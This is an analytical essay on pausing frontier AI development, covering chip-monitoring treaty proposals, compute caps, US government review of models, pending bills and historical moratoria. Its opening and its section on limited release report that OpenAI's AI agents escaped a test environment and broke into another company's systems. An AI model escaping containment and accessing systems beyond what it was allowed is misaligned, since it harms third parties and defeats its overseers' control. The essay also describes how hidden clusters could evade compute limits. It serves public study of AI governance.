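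OpenAI stopped some work on its own that summer. In July it disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It then found preliminary evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability defined in OpenAI's safety policy. At that level, a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the policy committed the company to pausing development at this level, and that the company had never before paused for safety reasons.

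The pause covered only part of the company's work. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. On 18 August its largest planned run was still on hold pending more evidence that its models behaved as intended. Smaller training runs, other research and product work continued.

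OpenAI set the condition for release and also judged whether the condition had been met. On 1 September it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached the Critical level and needed stronger safeguards. Two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra. The company had accepted extra work, since its new monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing needed for the tasks it covered. But it had paused to improve its precautions, much as the biologists did in 1974, and the pause delayed Astra's release only briefly.

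Under the *Coordinated Pausing* scheme, OpenAI's rivals would also have stopped in response to its finding. But days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic had said that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. In February it had dropped a pledge never to train a model unless it could guarantee beforehand that its safety measures were adequate. The new pledge would bind it only if its competitors stopped too. Kaplan said then that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone", as Nolan (2026) recounts in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*.

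OpenAI and Anthropic have also restricted who can use some of their models. In April 2026 Anthropic declined to release its Mythos model to the public because it was too good at finding software flaws. Axios wrote of the two companies that "neither is stopping" (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026).

Limited release is closer to publication restraint than to a pause. It can keep a dangerous tool away from criminals, but the developer still has the model and can use it to build the next one. In March, weeks before the public heard of Mythos, Anthropic staff estimated that it let them produce four times as much. Somebody could also steal a withheld model, or it could escape during testing, as OpenAI's agents did.

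Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher quoted in Willison (2026), argued that a leading company that truly wanted a slowdown would let everyone else use its best model but bar itself from using it for frontier research. The frontier could still advance, because a rival might use the model to build a better one, although Howard, who does not want a slowdown, thought this was impossible "by definition". The proposal is more useful as a test of whether a company sincerely wants a slowdown, and no leading company has adopted it.

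Calls for restraint increased in September. In a statement released by the New York State Assembly (2026), the sponsors of three state AI safety laws asked the companies to agree immediately on a framework for pacing development. On 6 September, Pachocki wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that no laboratory had solved alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend) well enough to continue at full speed for much longer. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until shared safety standards were in place.

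Six days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on developers to pace frontier AI development. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed it within nine hours. David Sacks, a former Trump official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that refusing would show the proposal was a bid for favourable regulation.

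A company in a prisoner's dilemma can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to go first, so its refusal does not prove that it was insincere. But the endorsements required little of the four, because none had committed to a particular limit. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) identified competition, the pursuit of profit and opposition from President Trump as the main obstacles to acting on them.

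### Counting and watching the chips

A coordinated pause needs some way to check who is complying. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, contains one of the most detailed plans for this. The United States and China would lead the agreement and try to bring in every other country. The plan for checking compliance depends on chips because training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive, specialised ones, and only a few factories make them.

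Governments would first locate existing chips, using sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity consumption, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. They would also track new chips from the factory. Owners would then have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, a common Nvidia chip, into a monitored data centre (16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025). Inspectors would have physical access to these data centres at first, because devices that could report a chip's activity reliably and remotely are still in development.

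Companies could keep running existing models in the data centres, but they would face limits on training new ones. The draft would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations in total, and would require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. This limit is strict, since training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, had already taken about four times the maximum.

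The limit on clusters supports the limit on training. If each H100 performs 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, sixteen of them would take about two weeks to reach 10²² operations and about four years to reach 10²⁴. Somebody with a legal, unmonitored cluster could therefore break the lower training threshold in weeks, but would need years to break the higher, more important one. A hundred such clusters working together perfectly would reach 10²⁴ in only two weeks, so the plan also depends on how well developers can spread a training run across many sites. AI companies continue to publish research on how to do this.

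Inspectors have to know where a chip is before they can monitor it, whereas a seismometer can record a nuclear test from another country. Inspectors might find most of the world's chips and still miss enough for a secret project.

The draft relies on sanctions against open violations and, as a last resort, on other countries disrupting the project. Because the draft would not destroy the chips, a country that expelled the inspectors could resume training quickly. Destroying the chips and the factories might lengthen the delay to a decade or more, but the world could no longer use existing AI systems. The Acheson–Lilienthal report made a similar trade-off, accepting a warning time of about a year so that countries could still have nuclear power.

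MIRI describes the conditions for lifting restrictions on AI development in more detail than earlier proposals did, but leaves the specifics open to negotiation. Governments might first require that alignment researchers have a record of solving problems over several years, that experts agree the researchers' methods would work on superintelligence, and that strong controls on misuse be in place. A single, internationally monitored project would then proceed cautiously.

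| Proposal or pause | What stops | Release condition | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 letter | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | Not specified |
| 2025 statement | Developing superintelligence | Scientific consensus on safety and strong public buy-in | Not specified |
| Anthropic's June 2026 post | Frontier development in several countries | Left open | Left open |
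| OpenAI's August 2026 pause | Some of its own training | Better safeguards and more evidence of alignment | OpenAI |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Large training runs and some AI research | A long record of success in alignment, with other safeguards | Presumably a council led by the United States and China |

To meet the demand for a long record, researchers would have to work with models small enough to be legal, but Pachocki argues that progress on alignment has usually come together with progress in AI generally. MIRI answers that the problems may get harder just when mistakes become irreversible, and that learning on ever more capable models is therefore a gamble. If Pachocki is right about the past, a halt would probably slow the research needed to end it, though it would also give researchers much more time.

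### Why a fixed cap weakens

A fixed limit on computation restrains AI less over time, because researchers keep finding more efficient methods. MIRI uses an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a training run at the legal maximum would achieve as much after three years as a run 27 times larger (3 × 3 × 3) would have achieved at the start.

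To keep the most capable legal model at the same level, governments would have to cut the cap from 10²⁴ to about 4 × 10²² operations within three years. By then, the hidden cluster of 16 chips, which at first needed four years to train a model of the forbidden level, could do so in less than two months. After a little over four years, somebody could train that model with 10²² operations, an amount the draft would neither forbid nor monitor.

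*The Closing Window* cites estimates ranging from threefold to sixtyfold a year, so threefold is the low end. At tenfold a year, a fixed cap would allow the equivalent of 1,000 times as much computation after three years. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven on its own, and inspectors might have no warning of another such discovery.

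This is why the draft also restricts research. MIRI estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to better training methods, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. Cryptography is a discouraging precedent because a researcher can work out an algorithm without any scarce material. But AI research is easier to control than mathematics because researchers usually need many chips to test whether an idea works at scale.

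That advantage could disappear if AI systems do the research. An inspector can interview a scientist who leaves a university for a secret laboratory, but thousands of copies of a model can do research in a data centre without anyone changing jobs. Anthropic's figures therefore strengthen the case for a pause, but they are also some evidence that a pause is becoming harder to enforce.

### How governments could lose the option

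In *The Closing Window*, published in August 2026, Peter Barnett of MIRI asks whether governments that do not want to restrain AI now could still do so later. Some obstacles would be reversible. A government that refuses inspections can change its mind, and companies that lobby against limits can lose influence. Barnett considers other changes almost impossible to undo, including the discovery of more efficient algorithms and the training of a dangerous model.

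Training matters so much because running a model takes far less equipment. A developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, but anyone with a copy can run it on a few. The largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. The developer also makes many copies during training. A country can show inspectors that it has dismantled a missile, but no known method can prove to another country that every copy of a model has been deleted.

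A halt after a dangerous model had been trained would have to cover the use of AI as well. Inspectors would need to watch small clusters and check what people were doing with them, which would be much more intrusive than what the current draft requires. It may already be too late to avoid this. Barnett counts as dangerous any model that can substantially help to develop a harmful successor, and it is unclear whether models that write most of a leading company's code meet that definition. He concedes that nobody knows where the point of no return is, and recommends acting early.

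The immediate steps he proposes are fairly modest. Governments would locate existing chips, require new ones to report their location, and encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying hardware. They would also make companies disclose what their models can do. Many of these measures would be useful even to a government that never wanted a pause. But compulsory tracking gives a state considerable power over an industry, and MIRI acknowledges that authorities could abuse that power.

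### China

The size of the American lead limits how long the United States could slow down without China before being overtaken. MIRI estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Working at half speed while China continued at full speed would make any lead last twice as long, so a six-month lead would last a year. Amodei accepts this limit, and wrote that slowing by more than the lead would let projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party pull ahead.

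The Trump administration drew a stronger conclusion. "We can't pause," the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 8 September, "because the Chinese won't pause." This is an objection to a unilateral pause, but not to an agreement that binds China and lets each side verify the other's compliance. Bessent also said that if China got ahead on AI, "nothing else matters". A government that believes this will want very good verification before it gives up any of its lead.

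Whether China would agree to a pause is uncertain. Goldstein thinks China is interested in safeguards mainly as a way to reduce the American advantage, and Berkowitz saw no sign in September that Chinese developers were reconsidering their pace as the Americans were. But a country that is behind has something to gain from a halt, which stops the leader from getting further ahead. This might attract China, but it could put off the United States, much as Gromyko's proposal to destroy American bombs first would have served the Soviet Union. MIRI lists the loss of the American technological lead among the drawbacks of its plan.

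MIRI therefore suggests building up to a treaty in stages, starting with measures that let each country learn more about the other. Barnett's examples include exchanging the locations of major AI data centres and information about what unreleased models can do. Revealing locations would be less risky than it was for Stalin in 1946, since the largest data centres are hard to hide from satellites. Disclosing the models' abilities would be harder, because it might show a rival which line of research to copy. Both governments may also refuse to open military data centres, where a secret project would be easiest to hide.

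## Government control of frontier AI companies

A pause like the one MIRI drafted would work only if governments had the power to make AI companies stop. By December 2026 the US government had forced one company to withdraw its best models and had influenced when another could release its own, but no law gave it general power over frontier AI, and companies still decided what to train. On the scale from advice to ownership, official policy was still at advice, but in practice the government had moved close to licensing the few companies with the most capable models.

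### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced how good its Mythos model was at hacking. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains the procedure. The NSA and other agencies design a classified test of hacking ability. A model that scores high enough becomes a "covered frontier model", and officials ask its developer for up to 30 days of access. The developer then releases the model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

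Developers can decline to take part, and the order rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The order is also mainly about hacking, so a model that could help someone design a biological virus, or do AI research without human help, would not qualify unless it was also good at hacking. The Congressional Research Service says 30 days may be too short to find the risks.

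The director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside the government can catch a mistake. It proposes that the evaluations be checked by research centres that take no money from AI developers, and that officials publish their criteria for choosing trusted partners. Early access to a model that is good at hacking lets a company find its own security weaknesses before criminals do, but a company that officials leave out has no published criteria to appeal to.

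### From voluntary review to "de facto licensing"

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and Anthropic had to withdraw them from the public. The government had used the same kind of power against encryption software until 2000.

Two weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had given to the government. Sam Altman said the company had planned an open launch but changed the plan at the government's request. According to the analysis firm Stratfor, OpenAI said it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default". The same day, Anthropic said the Commerce Department had cleared it to release Mythos 5 to a small set of approved organisations. On 8 July Axios reported that OpenAI had approval for a broad launch.

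On 4 August officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at the White House to agree on a framework for these reviews. The companies accepted it, but the administration does not plan to publish it. Most of what outsiders know comes from leaks, which are described in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026). The framework reportedly covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose a national security risk, though a person familiar with the briefing said that officials had not clearly defined either term.

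During the 30-day review, developers would reportedly keep the model in a secure environment and limit their own employees' access to it. This could slow a company that wants to use a new model to build the next one. But officials asked to receive models as close to launch as possible, and by then staff may have been using them for months, as Anthropic's staff had used Mythos before its announcement.

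The framework appears to exclude open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These include the Chinese models that most worry the U.S. government. The exclusion may also hurt American companies that release open models, because customers might prefer a product that looks government-approved.

Conner (2026) calls the result a "de facto AI model licensing system" in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal site Lawfare. Conner argues this at more length in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. No single step created a licence, but together the steps let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it first and when the public can use it. The action against Anthropic showed other companies what might happen if they refused.

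As long as companies remember what happened in June, that one example can be enough to make them agree to wait without any threat from officials. Suppose a 30-day wait would cost a company $1 billion in lost sales and an export ban would cost it $10 billion. The company should agree to wait if it thinks refusing carries more than a 10 percent chance of a ban.

People on the right reached the same conclusion as the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that frequently criticises Trump. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the order in June as a de facto "involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Nolan that it looked more arbitrary and burdensome than the Biden administration's approach.

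"Licensing" fairly describes what happened to Mythos and GPT-5.6, but the word makes the arrangement sound more orderly than it is. A drug company applying to the FDA knows the criteria and can challenge a refusal in court, whereas an AI company has no published criteria to meet and breaks no law by declining a review. This leaves the government free to treat companies differently. Conner accepts that the restrictions on Mythos may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with compulsory disclosure and court review.

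The restrictions have also been temporary so far. Anthropic released a later version of Fable to the general public in November. The restrictions applied to release, so the companies could keep training more capable models. The NSA's reported request that companies stop some codebreaking research went further, but the agency disputes that it made the request.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

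The government had already pressured Anthropic in February 2026 over how the military could use its models. The Defense Department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Dario Amodei said publicly that officials had threatened to label the company a "supply chain risk" and to invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president direct private companies' production for national defence. Amodei pointed out that the first threat implied Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential.

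The department chose the label, which can shut a company out of military work. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked it, finding that it was probably retaliation for Anthropic's public statements. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation while it considered the case. According to the Center for American Progress, the legal fight was still under way in August, and OpenAI had signed its own contract for classified work the day after the government acted against Anthropic.

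Using the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic change Claude would have been a government takeover by direct command, even though the company would have kept its owners. The spring rulings concerned the government's power to punish a supplier. They did not decide whether the law allows it to direct one in this way, because the department did not carry out its threat to use the Act.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

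In September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies committed to stronger internal security, independent safety evaluations and oversight by their boards, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*. Trump has called the accord "morally binding", which suggests that no court could enforce it.

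The accord also encourages the companies to meet regularly and set safety standards. Rivals that agree to slow down could face antitrust lawsuits. Official encouragement may reassure them, but it does not change the law.

Trump then created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to put the accord into practice. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force met on 15 October and adopted a charter that gives it until 12 February 2027 to settle how the government should handle AI. At the meeting, members commissioned a report on the risks but discussed no new laws or rules. They also warned companies that the task force would not tolerate "delayed notification" of incidents. Emil Michael of the Defense Department, one of the task force's leaders, is building a system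 for companies to report them.

The task force later gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). An auditor can find dangers that a company missed or ignored. But no federal statute requires these audits, and an auditor hired by the company has no power to stop a model's release.

*Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that Scott Kupor, another of the task force's leaders, and other officials see audits and reports to company boards as rivalling traditional oversight, because misleading investors about them could have serious legal consequences. Securities law could deter a listed company from hiding a bad audit, but it would do less to deter one that disclosed a serious risk and went ahead anyway.

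In the Council on Foreign Relations article, a former chief AI officer of the NSA expects the six companies to form a self-regulatory organisation. Clayton oversaw one such body, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, when he chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission. It is hard for a few firms to capture because it has thousands of members and an independent board. Six AI companies could much more easily write standards that suited all of them.

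The administration is divided. Curi reports that the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, have encouraged some oversight, while David Sacks and Michael worry that it could slow development or protect the leading companies from competition. Kupor denied any real difference with the president on the main point, that "we need to win".

### Three bills on who may block a model

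Congress has been slower than the White House. In July, two House members introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to shut them down, and would let the government order a shutdown, according to Baeza Garcia (2026) in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that senators from both parties then negotiated over a draft that would have let officials block unsafe models but would also have overridden state AI laws. Those talks had stalled by the end of September, according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

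By early December members had put forward three broader proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and leave states free to pass stronger laws. The table is based on the comparison by Hashim and colleagues.

| Bill | Who tests models | Who may block a model | Limits on the pace of development |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary, if a model seems unacceptably dangerous | Yes, the regulator could limit growth in capabilities or in the resources used |
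| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | The regulator, whose approval every covered release would need | None directly |
| FRONTIER Act, as revised | Independent organisations | The government, but without binding federal safety standards | None directly |

The MONITOR Act would give a legal basis to something like the administration's current practice. The original FRONTIER Act, from July, was much weaker. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI regulation, complained that it let developers decide whether to release a dangerous model and that it overrode state laws immediately, although the private auditing it relied on would take years to develop. The revised bill changes both provisions.

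The original bill also defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The lawmakers wanted to supervise models above this threshold, which is 100 times the level at which MIRI's draft treaty would ban training altogether.

Only the SAFE AI Act would regulate how companies develop models as well as whether they can release them. Evaluators would test models before companies used them internally. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, could set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into development, and could require a set amount of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that these powers could in effect ban fully automated AI research. The bill would come close to a takeover, although private companies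 would still own the models and choose their projects within the limits.

A limit on growth in capabilities would be as hard to apply as the one in the 2023 letter. A limit on inputs, like MIRI's cap, would weaken as methods improved. If a company could only double its computation each year while its methods became three times as efficient, its effective computation could still grow sixfold a year.

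The bill's other weakness is that most of its rules would take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. If efficiency tripled each year, a given amount of computation would accomplish about five times as much by then.

Any of the three bills would also need capable officials. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on OpenAI's plan for federal regulation, argues that a requirement to test models before release is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with the models. It suggests that with only about five frontier companies, government testing might be faster and more independent than testing by a new private industry of assessors. That supports the SAFE AI Act's approach, if Congress pays for enough evaluators.

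None of these bills is close to becoming law. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy published the SAFE AI Act only as a discussion draft, on 2 December, and Maloy is its one Republican sponsor. Bills that have not passed lapse when the new Congress meets in January, so the sponsors will have to start again. Even if Congress passed one, the president could veto it.

### Public ownership and a state-run project

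Unlike these measures, Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal would give the public a 50 percent stake in AI companies, and with it half of any profits. The government's control would depend on the shares' voting rights and on who appoints the directors.

The government's investment in Intel shows how little control a stake can bring. In August 2025 it agreed to take about 10 percent of the chipmaker without a board seat, and it promised to vote with the directors on most matters. In June 2026 it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, though it had no comparable stake in that company. A large government stake could even make restraint harder. If a pause cost a company $10 billion in profit, a government that owned half the company would bear $5 billion of the loss.

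A state-run project would be a bigger change than a government stake in a company. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at most kinds of mental work. Earlier that year Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that the government would take charge of such a project by 2027 or 2028. He did not expect it to seize the AI companies, and thought they might work with it as defence contractors do.

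The US government has not adopted such a plan. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 tells national security agencies to work with industry, make the best commercial models widely available to their staff and help companies protect their data centres. The companies would still build the models, and the government would be a privileged customer.

### The case for a takeover

A takeover could reduce the number of people who can start something dangerous. Suppose five companies could each build a dangerous system, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe to proceed. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one proceeds is 41 percent (1 − 0.9⁵). A single government project would be safer only if its chance of making that mistake were below 41 percent. If the companies tended to make the same mistakes, the chance that at least one proceeds would be lower,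 and so would the threshold for the government project.

So the argument requires a government that is fairly cautious and can either stop companies abroad or accept that they will continue. Truman had sole authority over the hydrogen bomb and chose to build it. Bessent has said that the United States can't pause, and Kupor has said that it needs to win, which suggests that the current administration would use sole authority similarly.

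Better security is a second possible benefit. A government could make theft harder by keeping models in guarded facilities and vetting the staff. This would help if the government protected secrets better than the companies do, and if rivals depended on theft to keep up. Soviet spies infiltrated the Manhattan Project despite its strict security. The Congressional Research Service warns that even the information gathered under Order 14409 could become a target, because it includes sensitive details about several companies' models in one place.

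Public control might also remove the pressure to release a product before a competitor does. This would make AI safer only if officials faced less pressure from elections and military rivalry than companies face from customers and investors. The Atomic Energy Commission had no shareholders, but it still built nuclear weapons during the arms race. Partial government ownership would not remove the profit motive, because the Treasury would share in the profits.

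The argument about China is stronger, because only governments can sign a treaty and open their country's data centres to foreign inspectors. But they can do so without owning the industry, just as inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention visit privately owned chemical plants. A takeover would be necessary only if American law could not give officials enough access to private data centres or enough power to stop training. The SAFE AI Act would supply much of the power to stop training without public ownership, though it would do nothing to make China agree to a treaty.

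### The case against

Control over a very capable AI system might let a president evade the usual limits on the office. Conner gives a small example: under current practice, the administration could secretly name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner but not the Democratic National Committee. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, fears that officials could demand political concessions from a company in return for letting it release a product. If the government ran the only project, it would not need to bargain with companies.

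The danger of government control depends on whether courts, Congress and the staff could find out about an abuse and stop it. Leaving AI to a handful of chief executives also concentrates power, but they compete with one another and a government can regulate them. If the government itself builds the most powerful systems, no comparable outside authority oversees it.

Military priorities could also displace civilian ones. Anthropic refused two uses of Claude and defended the refusal in court, which the head of a government laboratory could hardly do. This objection is weaker if Congress gives the project to a civilian agency with a non-military purpose, though the Atomic Energy Commission was a civilian agency and still made nuclear weapons.

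Secrecy would probably grow under government control. The administration already keeps its review framework private, and nuclear secrecy long outlasted the war that justified it. Keeping a model's files secret protects them from thieves, but if officials also hid accidents and safety research, outside scientists could not correct mistakes and other countries could not learn from them. A law could require the project to publish safety findings, though the officials running it would probably decide what was too sensitive to publish.

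Researchers might leave if the government took over. Many come from abroad and could struggle to get security clearances (Fermi and Szilard met similar distrust in 1940), and others would refuse to work on weapons. Their departure would hurt a project meant to stay ahead of China but might help one meant to slow development, unless those who left were the most worried about safety or resumed the same work in another country.

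Finally, China might treat an American state project as a weapons programme and speed up its own. Katzke and Futerman make this one of their main objections in *The Manhattan Trap*, which argues that a race to superintelligence would defeat its own purpose. The objection assumes that China is not already going as fast as it can, and that it would find a government project more threatening than private companies that already work with the Pentagon. China would have less reason for alarm if the United States took control to stop training and invited inspectors to confirm that it had stopped, but the 2024 proposal was for a programme to win the race.

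## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The eight historical episodes began on very different terms.

| Case | Who had to agree | Bottleneck | Release condition | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission, 1939–45 | In 1939, every laboratory able to do the work; from 1940, American journal editors | Journals, for papers but not for research | Publication would do no harm | None in 1939; from 1940, reviewers saw the papers |
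| Atomic weapons, 1945–50 | The United States and the Soviet Union | Uranium and the plants that process it | Working safeguards | International ownership and inspection, proposed only |
| Nuclear tests, 1958–61 | The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain (France stayed out) | Weapons and test sites, all in government hands | Fixed dates at first; for the Soviet Union, a Western test | Remote instruments, weak for small underground tests |
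| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | A small field of biologists | Research funding, used only after the pause | Better knowledge of the hazards, or adequate containment | Publication and colleagues' scrutiny |
| Cryptography, 1977–2000 | Academics, later software companies | None for ideas; export licences for products | None | Authors chose whether to submit papers |
| Flu viruses, since 2012 | 39 researchers, later anyone with US funding | Specialised laboratories and federal money | Time for discussion; later, an official assessment or policy | Publication; later, declarations and audits |
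| Heritable editing, since 2015 | Everyone able to edit an embryo | Fertility clinics | Safety and broad social consensus | No routine checks |
| Mirror bacteria, since 2024 | A few specialised laboratories and their funders | Money, skill and the ingredients of mirror DNA | Compelling evidence against extraordinary danger | None yet |
| Frontier AI | Five or six American companies, their Chinese rivals and both governments | Advanced chips | None agreed | Chip monitoring, proposed only |

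Their outcomes varied just as widely.

| Case | Gain from defecting | How long restraint held | How it ended | Government's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | Credit and funding; later, help towards a bomb | The 1939 plan failed within weeks; the 1940 secrecy lasted through the war | Congress made nuclear secrecy permanent | Took over the secrecy and the research |
| Atomic weapons | The most powerful weapon in the world | No agreement took effect | The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 | Was the party racing |
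| Nuclear tests | Better warheads | Almost three years | The Soviet Union resumed testing | Held itself back, then raced |
| Recombinant DNA | Earlier publication | Seven months | Biologists agreed on safety rules | Backed the scientists' rules through funding |
| Cryptography | Credit, then a large market | Voluntary review, less than a decade; export controls, until 2000 | Researchers ignored the review, and industry fought the controls | Tried to gain control and failed |
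| Flu viruses | Papers and grants | One year, then three; a third suspension began in 2025 | Researchers ended the first pause; case-by-case review replaced the second | Replaced the researchers' pause with its own |
| Heritable editing | Fame, perhaps customers | Three years until the first known breach | Continues | Backed the norm with criminal law |
| Mirror bacteria | Very little so far | Since December 2024, untested | Continues | Adopted a US funding ban |
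| Frontier AI | Very large profits, perhaps military power | No joint pause; OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks | OpenAI resumed once it judged its safeguards adequate | Reviews new models, but wants to win the race |

The length of a pause is a poor measure of its success. The biologists resumed their work after seven months because they had agreed on safety rules, as planned. The nuclear test moratorium lasted almost five times as long and ended when the Soviet Union resumed testing, with 45 explosions in 65 days.

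### Five explanations

Members of a small group can find one another, agree on terms and notice who is missing. Small numbers may also help because each member bears a larger share of the harm it causes by breaking an agreement. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a working paper on failures of cooperation, traces this argument to the economist Thomas Schelling. Suppose breaking an agreement gains the defector 10 and does 30 of harm, spread evenly over the group. A defector in a group of two suffers 15 of the harm and loses 5 overall, while a defector in a group of ten suffers 3 and gains 7 overall. The biologists of 1974 fit this explanation well. The atomic negotiations fit it worst, because they failed even though only two governments really mattered. A Soviet bomb mainly threatened other countries, so Stalin did not expect to bear an equal share of the harm.

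A controllable bottleneck lets someone enforce restraint on people who would rather carry on. Cryptography had no such bottleneck, and the NSA could not contain it. The recombinant DNA pause fits this pattern worst, because it held although nobody withheld money or materials; the biologists were willing to stop. Even a good bottleneck is not enough if the rival has its own supply, as the Soviet Union did with uranium. Bottlenecks may work better against latecomers. President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but Vermeer counts only ten that have ever acquired them, out of dozens that could have.

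Restraint may be easier when people have little to gain privately from going ahead. This fits mirror bacteria, which nobody yet has much reason to make. It also helps explain the test moratorium, since the nuclear powers had just finished a round of tests and had less to gain from starting another right away. It fits heritable editing worst, because He Jiankui went ahead without any established market. People act on the gain they expect, and he apparently expected acclaim.

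The recombinant DNA pause also had a clear and reachable release condition, and a meeting was already planned where biologists could discuss it. Wartime secrecy over fission fits this pattern least well, because American physicists withheld their results from publication for years without a date or a test for releasing them. But they could continue their research, so they had less reason to care about when the restriction would end than people who must stop work altogether.

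Governments often restrict technologies without setting a condition for lifting the restrictions. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined a group of treaties, including the Biological Weapons Convention and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, and found that none specified what the parties would have to achieve for the treaty to end. Most instead explained how a dissatisfied country could leave. This approach suits a ban that governments hope to keep permanently, but it is less helpful for a pause that most supporters want to lift eventually.

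Vermeer puts more weight on shared belief in the danger, and argues that an AI moratorium is unlikely to succeed without it. Shared belief explains why biologists cooperated and cryptographers did not, but it fits the atomic negotiations badly. By 1946 everyone had seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima, yet both governments continued their weapons programmes. A government that fears a rival's weapon has a reason to build its own, whereas fear of an accident that would also hurt the builder, such as an escaped bacterium, is a reason to stop.

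### Causes that come together

If each of the five explanatory factors is either present or absent, there are 32 possible combinations. Eight cases can cover at most a quarter of them, and these eight cover fewer because the same factors often occur together. The recombinant DNA pause involved a small field, little immediate profit, an achievable condition for lifting the restrictions, and widespread concern. Cryptography in the 1990s had none of these, so comparing the two cases cannot show which difference mattered.

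Small numbers and low gain are especially hard to separate because a new field usually has few members and no products. If it becomes profitable, more people join, and they have more to lose from a halt. Vermeer connects this with the Collingridge dilemma, which is that people can easily change a technology's course while it is new, but by the time they can see the harm it does, changing course has become difficult.

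It is also hard to separate what people believed about a danger from what they stood to gain. Interest in banning recombinant DNA research faded as its commercial promise grew, and the flu researchers who vouched for their experiments wanted to resume them. People may play down a danger when taking it seriously would mean giving up a reward. People who take a danger seriously may also avoid the field, leaving it to those who don't. The records of what people believed before they had anything to gain are not good enough to tell these explanations apart.

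The cases are also not independent of one another. Berg and Baltimore helped to organise both Asilomar and the 2015 summit on gene editing, and Paul Keim modelled the flu pause partly on the 1974 pause. Their similarities may come from people copying an earlier success. Hatz describes related worries among scholars of nuclear history, who have one case to study, a possibly biased record and no way to find out what would have happened otherwise. Nobody can know, for example, whether American physicists would still have kept quiet in 1940 if there had been no war.

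### What governments changed

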